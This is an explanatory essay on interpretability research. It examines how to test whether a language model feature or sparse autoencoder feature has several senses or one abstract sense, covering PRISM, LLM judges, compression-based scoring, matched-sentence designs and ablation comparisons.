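Most methods ask for one description per feature, which makes a second sense easy to miss. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues ask for five. Their method, PRISM, has four steps:

1. Run a model on web text in passages of 512 tokens, and average the feature's activation over each passage. Choose 1,000 passages spread evenly through the top 1%.
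2. Convert each passage into an embedding, and sort the embeddings into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre.
3. Take the 20 most strongly activating passages in each cluster, mark the most active tokens, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what the passages share.
4. Embed the five descriptions and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A high average suggests one concept and a low average suggests several.

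To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that contain the concept. They compared the feature's average activation on these texts with that on 1,000 random texts. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a text written for the description activates the feature more strongly than a random text. A useless description should score about 0.5.

The table gives averages over about 60 features per model. The single-description method was OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models. Output-Centric also uses the words a feature makes more likely.

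| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single-description method | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The comparison between 0.85 and 0.64 is unequal because PRISM had five attempts and OpenAI's method had one. As a check, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions written for other neurons. The mean score fell to 0.52, but the best of the five wrong descriptions still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single real description.

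The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is better evidence for PRISM, since both figures are the best of five. It shows that PRISM's descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but not that five descriptions are more accurate than one. Showing that would require giving the rival method five attempts too, or testing each set of descriptions as a whole. AUC can't test a whole set, because it measures whether a description leads to activation, not whether the descriptions together cover the text that activates the feature.

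The SAE results are much weaker, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because their published formula counts a tie as a failure, and a rarely active SAE feature can have exactly zero activation on many texts of both kinds.

Suppose a feature is inactive on 90% of random texts but on only half of those written for its description. The description is clearly informative. Its AUC would be about 0.70 if ties counted as half a success, but about 0.48 under the published formula. If the researchers' program follows the formula, its treatment of ties could also explain a mean as low as 0.43.

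### Why different labels do not prove several senses

PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a feature with one meaning. This does no harm if the five labels are similar. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, nearly all of the labels Gemini generated included units of time, and their high average similarity correctly suggested a single concept. Low similarity is harder to interpret because it can arise in several ways.

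Varied examples of one abstract concept can produce dissimilar labels. A feature for errors in computer code might get "division by zero", "misspelled variable names" and "text supplied where a number is required". Each label is accurate, but none describes what the cases share. The clusters are also based on whole passages of 512 tokens, so they may reflect the passages' topics even if the feature responds to the same few words in all of them.

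Gemini's instructions make this worse for features that respond to a word form. Kopf and colleagues told it not to list the marked words or quote from the texts, but to look for "overarching concepts". This rules out the correct explanation of a feature for the word "bank", which would have to name the word, so the feature could get one label about finance and another about rivers.

The PRISM paper's main example is a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. The neuron may respond to each of these separately, or it may respond just to the indefinite article, which appears in "a week", "a bad experience" and "a neighbour". Testing the neuron on articles in other settings would show whether the article alone is enough to activate it.

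An average also hides the pattern of similarities. Suppose five labels form a set of three and a set of two, with similarities of 0.9 within the sets and 0.3 between them. The average is (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3)/10 = 0.54. Five loosely related labels, each with a similarity of 0.54 to the others, have the same average. The first case looks like two senses and the second more like a gradual spread, so researchers should publish all ten pairwise similarities.

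Similar labels don't prove that a feature has a single sense either, because the score doesn't measure whether the labels are right. The Gemma SAE features had the most similar labels of the four groups, but the lowest AUC. Labels for the same Llama neuron were often about as dissimilar as labels picked at random from different neurons. Those neurons may respond to many unrelated things, or the labels may be poor.

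The human check covered only six features, each already divided into five clusters. One of the paper's authors labelled the clusters and rated how coherent each feature seemed, without seeing Gemini's descriptions. Kopf and colleagues report a high correlation between these ratings and the similarity scores but give no figure. With six features, even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rater also could not choose how many clusters each feature had.

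PRISM can also miss senses, because it samples only the top 1% of passages. If the feature's strongest activations were all on shorelines, page margins might never appear. But sampling weaker activations can produce poor descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues drew passages from the lowest quarter of a neuron's activations, the best of five descriptions averaged 0.69, little better than descriptions borrowed from other neurons.

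### What judges are told to count as one meaning

Researchers can also ask a language model directly whether a feature's examples belong together. The answer depends heavily on the instructions.

Meng and colleagues used such a judge to select reliable explanations for training. Under their instructions, the judge accepts a comma-separated list only if the terms "describe one unified local property". A list that mixes meanings gets a low score even if every excerpt matches one of its items. The judge also rates whether the marked words have the same meaning or function across excerpts, and similar topics don't count. To be selected, an explanation had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both consistency and specificity and match at least seven of eight excerpts.

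Strict rules suit this purpose, because discarding a good explanation does little harm when there are many others. They are less suitable for counting senses, because a feature with two clear senses would fail just as one with no describable pattern would. Before designing the filter, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of one SAE by hand and found no coherent pattern in the strongest excerpts for 155 of them. Some of those 155 could have two or three senses that a list would describe well, and others could have an abstract sense that the inspectors didn't notice.

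*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge more freedom to generalise. The paper used short lists of concepts to describe directions inside CLIP, a model that connects images with text. GPT-5-mini rated each list from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear meaning), and a list's theme could be "abstract (inferred from conceptual overlap)". One example in the instructions, a list of the colour red, poppies, apples and Ferraris, receives a 5 under the theme "red objects".

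"Red objects" is a reasonable guess, but the judge sees only the list, so it cannot check whether the direction also responds to fire engines or to green apples. The lists are also likely to look coherent because the program that writes them favours concepts similar to those already chosen. Gentile and colleagues separately measure how closely each list reproduces the direction, so coherence isn't their only evidence.

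A judge following their instructions would probably give "shorelines, page margins" a high score for the theme "edges". Under Meng and colleagues' instructions, the score would depend on whether the judge thought "being an edge" was specific enough to count as one property. Neither score would show how the feature behaves on any other edge.

Tests that generate new sentences can have the same gap. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model for five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not. The first five should be literal examples of the explanation, "without trying to generalize", and need not include every group it mentions. The other five should be completely unrelated to the explanation. This can check whether an explanation is roughly right, but "edges" and "shorelines; page margins" could both pass with the same ten sentences.

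### A procedure for deciding

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods that researchers have used separately. Its thresholds are suggestions and not established standards.

1. Test the feature on members of the abstract category that were not among the original excerpts.
2. Compare the broad explanation with the list on held-out text, with a charge for length.
3. Have independent judges sort the active excerpts into groups.
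4. Vary the word and the meaning separately.
5. Compare the feature's effect on the model's output in each group.

The first test matters most, because the hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly on unseen cases. Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature might have represented Python bugs, typing errors or faulty code in general. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid input, which involve no misspelling.

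The explanation "errors in code" predicts all these results. The evidence is persuasive, though the researchers reported individual examples rather than a success rate. They also suspect that other features represent other kinds of error, so this one may not cover the whole category.

Choosing the unseen cases fairly is difficult. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring whether features respond to all the text they should, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. A researcher who hopes to confirm "edges" may unconsciously choose edges that resemble shorelines. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should therefore make the list. A program could help by drawing kinds of edge at random from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy.

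### Charging for length

A list can always be made to fit by adding more items, which is why the definition test in linguistics restricts the word "or". Charging for length is a less rigid restriction. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines an explanation's description length as the number of bits needed to transmit it, and prefers the shortest explanation that does the task. The paper applies this to whole SAEs, but the idea also works for sentences:

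total cost = bits for the explanation + bits for correcting its mistakes

Suppose each word takes 14 bits to encode, enough to choose among about 16,000 words. "Edges" then takes 14 bits and "shorelines or page margins" takes 56. If an explanation wrongly predicts a share e of n excerpts, identifying the mistakes takes about n × H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The table shows the bits needed if "edges" is wrong for 15% of excerpts and "shorelines or page margins" is wrong for 10%.

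| Held-out excerpts | "edges" | "shorelines or page margins" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 + 122 = 136 bits | 56 + 94 = 150 bits |
| 2,000 | 14 + 1,220 = 1,234 bits | 56 + 938 = 994 bits |

The broad explanation scores better with 200 excerpts, despite making more mistakes, but the list scores better with 2,000 because there is then enough evidence to justify its extra words. The penalty for extra words therefore matters most in small tests, where an additional item might fit only by luck.

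The held-out text must contain other edges. Otherwise, both explanations make the same predictions, and "edges" wins by 42 bits only because it is shorter. The number of bits counted for each word is also a choice, and the result depends on English vocabulary, as it does in the definition test. A small difference between two totals shouldn't be used to choose between explanations.

### Sorting excerpts and changing words

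In the third test, several judges independently sort the active excerpts into as many groups as they like, including just one. If the judges form similar groups, the excerpts divide clearly. If their groups differ, the excerpts are more likely to vary gradually. Pairwise ratings and usage graphs can serve the same purpose. Sorting shows only that the excerpts differ, so it is mainly useful for choosing which groups to compare in the other tests.

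The fourth test uses the same design that Ait Hou and Hwa used for whole words and meanings:

| | About an edge | Not about an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "edge" | "a vase near the edge of the table" | "a slight edge over their rivals" |
| Doesn't contain "edge" | "a chip in the rim of the cup" | "a boat in the middle of the lake" |

A feature for edges should be active in the left-hand column, and a feature for the written word should be active in the top row. A feature that is active only in the top left-hand cell needs both the word and the meaning.

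Templeton and colleagues found a feature that depends on meaning. It is active on the name "bar" when a program defines "bar" as a function that adds two numbers, or as one that calls another function to add them, but not when "bar" multiplies them. The written name is the same in every case, so it can't explain the difference.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, offer a measure that needs no matched sentences. They calculate how strongly a small change to each token in the preceding text would affect a feature's activation. After converting these influences into shares p(t) that add up to 1, they take the entropy:

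H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 4 bits if 16 tokens share it equally. Lin and colleagues compared pairs of features, one known to depend on context and the other driven by a particular token. The context-dependent feature had the higher H in 73% to 84% of pairs.

A low value is a reason to suspect that a feature responds to a word form, but it doesn't rule out an abstract sense. A feature for edges might respond to "shoreline", "rim" and "border" almost regardless of the surrounding text. The evidence that the measure tracks abstraction is also mixed. Features with higher values were less likely to be activated by inserting a relevant token (rank correlation −0.46), as expected of abstract features. But they were somewhat more likely to stop activating when a paraphrase kept the meaning (0.27), the opposite of what one would expect.

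### Comparing effects on output

The final test is whether the feature does the same thing in both groups. A researcher could remove the feature's contribution from shoreline excerpts and from margin excerpts, and record how the model's predictions change in each.

Ait Hou and Hwa made this kind of comparison for GPT-2's neurons, using 53 ambiguous words. They removed neurons that responded to one sense of a word and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the neurons for a word's second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences that used that sense, but by only 0.10 on sentences that used the first.

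The result for the first sense was less clear. Removing its neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 on the matching sentences, but removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64 on the same sentences, so the change of 0.55 could be noise. Comparing effects across groups requires a similar control.

Similar effects are weak evidence for a single sense, because an SAE feature adds the same direction to the model's activations wherever it is active. Only later processing can make its effect on shorelines differ from its effect on margins. Features that are active on quite different input can also have similar effects. Zhang and Wang describe two features in Pythia-160M with similar directions. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they were active together at only 7 of 366 positions. Adding either direction to the same prompts had almost the same effect on the model's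 output, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise separates how many concepts a feature represents from what happens when someone strengthens or weakens it. The effect test is most useful when results differ between the groups. If removing the feature harms predictions about shorelines but leaves those about margins unchanged, a single explanation would hide a difference that a researcher needs to know about.

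### Shorelines and page margins

Suppose a researcher applies the first test to the feature that is active on shorelines and page margins. A colleague who hasn't seen the activations lists 20 other kinds of edge, including the edge of a forest, the rim of a cup and the hem of a skirt. The researcher finds one excerpt for each kind, because four excerpts about cups would probably all give the same result and provide little more evidence than one.

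The test also needs two comparison sets, one of 20 new excerpts about shorelines and margins and one of 20 excerpts about nearby things that aren't edges, such as the middle of a lake. If the feature is active on 18 of the first set and 1 of the second, it responds reliably to shorelines and margins and not to lakes or pages in general.

The table shows three possible results for the other edges. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula, where p is the share of active excerpts, n is 20 and z is 1.96:

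(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Other edges that activate the feature | 95% interval | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.64 to 0.95 | One abstract sense, "edges" |
| 9 of 20 | 0.26 to 0.66 | Undecided |
| 2 of 20 | 0.03 to 0.30 | Two senses, "shorelines" and "page margins" |

With 17 of 20, the whole interval is above one half, and the rate is close to the 18 of 20 for familiar cases. The explanation "edges" predicted this result, unlike the list. The researcher still has to check that the excerpts don't all contain the word "edge", since a feature for that word would give the same result.

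A result of 2 of 20 means "edges" is clearly too broad. If the feature is active on both new shorelines and new margins, the natural conclusion is that it has two senses. But a narrower abstract sense could also fit. A beach and a page margin are both strips that run alongside a boundary, so perhaps the feature would also respond to roadside verges. To avoid Ruhl's problem of inventing categories until one fits, the researcher should decide beforehand how many abstract senses to test, perhaps three, and accept the list of two senses if they all fail.

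### What 9 out of 20 could mean

If the result is intermediate, more excerpts may not show which explanation is right. If the feature were active on 36 of 80 other edges, still 45%, the interval would narrow to 0.35–0.56, but that would only be stronger evidence that the feature responds to some edges and not others.

The researcher should first look again at the familiar cases, shorelines and margins. The feature is active on 18 of 20 new ones but only 9 of 20 other edges, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the feature were active on only 10 of the 20 new shorelines and margins, 9 of 20 other edges would be about as many as the explanation "edges" predicts. The feature would then be unreliable on every kind of edge, and the researcher would have no reason to treat shorelines and margins as special.

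The next step is to check which nine edges activated the feature. Perhaps it was active on eight of nine outer limits of flat areas, such as fields and car parks, but on only one of eleven edges of objects, such as cups and blades. The explanation "the outer limits of flat areas" would then fit these results and also cover shorelines and margins. Because this explanation came from the data, it needs a test on new excerpts.

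If no narrower category emerges, activation strength may help. Suppose activations average 8 on shorelines, 6 on riverbanks, 4 on roadsides and 2 on the rims of cups. This looks like a gradual spread, and the count of nine depends mostly on the researcher's activation threshold. Yes/no scoring is poorly suited to such a feature. Zhang and Wang propose giving a judge three excerpts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asking the judge to order them by activation. In a test on 80 artificial features, this method always scored a correct explanation above one that swapped high and medium activations. Yes/no methods scored the correct one higher for at most 22 features.

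Zhang and Wang treat correct ordering as evidence of monosemanticity, but an explanation that accurately lists two senses could also pass the test. Correct ordering is better evidence of how well an explanation predicts activation strength. The test suits the explanation "Shorelines and, more weakly, other edges" because it ranks shorelines above other edges.

Finally, another feature may be active on the other 11 edges. The model may then have one abstract sense of "edge" that the SAE has divided between two features. Zhang and Wang call this sharding when the two features have nearly the same direction but are active in different places. Across the SAEs they examined, an average of 21.5% of pairs with similar directions were active at largely separate positions. The explanation for the first feature should still be narrow, but that doesn't mean the model has no general concept of an edge.

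### When the tests conflict

The tests measure different things, so counting how many favor each explanation isn't enough to choose between them. If the feature is active on 17 of 20 other edges but judges sort shorelines and margins into separate groups, "edges" is still the better explanation, because the difference the judges found between the texts doesn't affect whether the feature is active.

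A conflict with the fourth test is more serious. If the feature is active on "a slight edge over their rivals" and inactive on "the rim of the cup", the other results may be due to the word "edge". The researcher should repeat the first test with excerpts that don't contain it, and prefer the explanation "the word *edge*" if the feature is no longer active.

If unseen edges support "edges" but the list scores better overall on held-out text, other edges may be rare in that text, or judges may be reading "edges" too broadly and counting competitive advantages as edges. Adding more kinds of edge would address the first problem, and changing the explanation to "physical edges" might solve the second. If the list still scores better, the broad explanation is probably missing an exception.

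If the feature is active on only 2 of 20 other edges but has the same effect in both groups, the two results are compatible. The researcher can describe two senses for the input and one effect for the output.

The tests will not always settle whether a feature has several senses or one abstract sense. A researcher can then report what the tests found, as in "shorelines and page margins; also active on 9 of 20 other kinds of edge". This is longer than "edges", but readers can see which cases the researcher tested and how often the broader category held.
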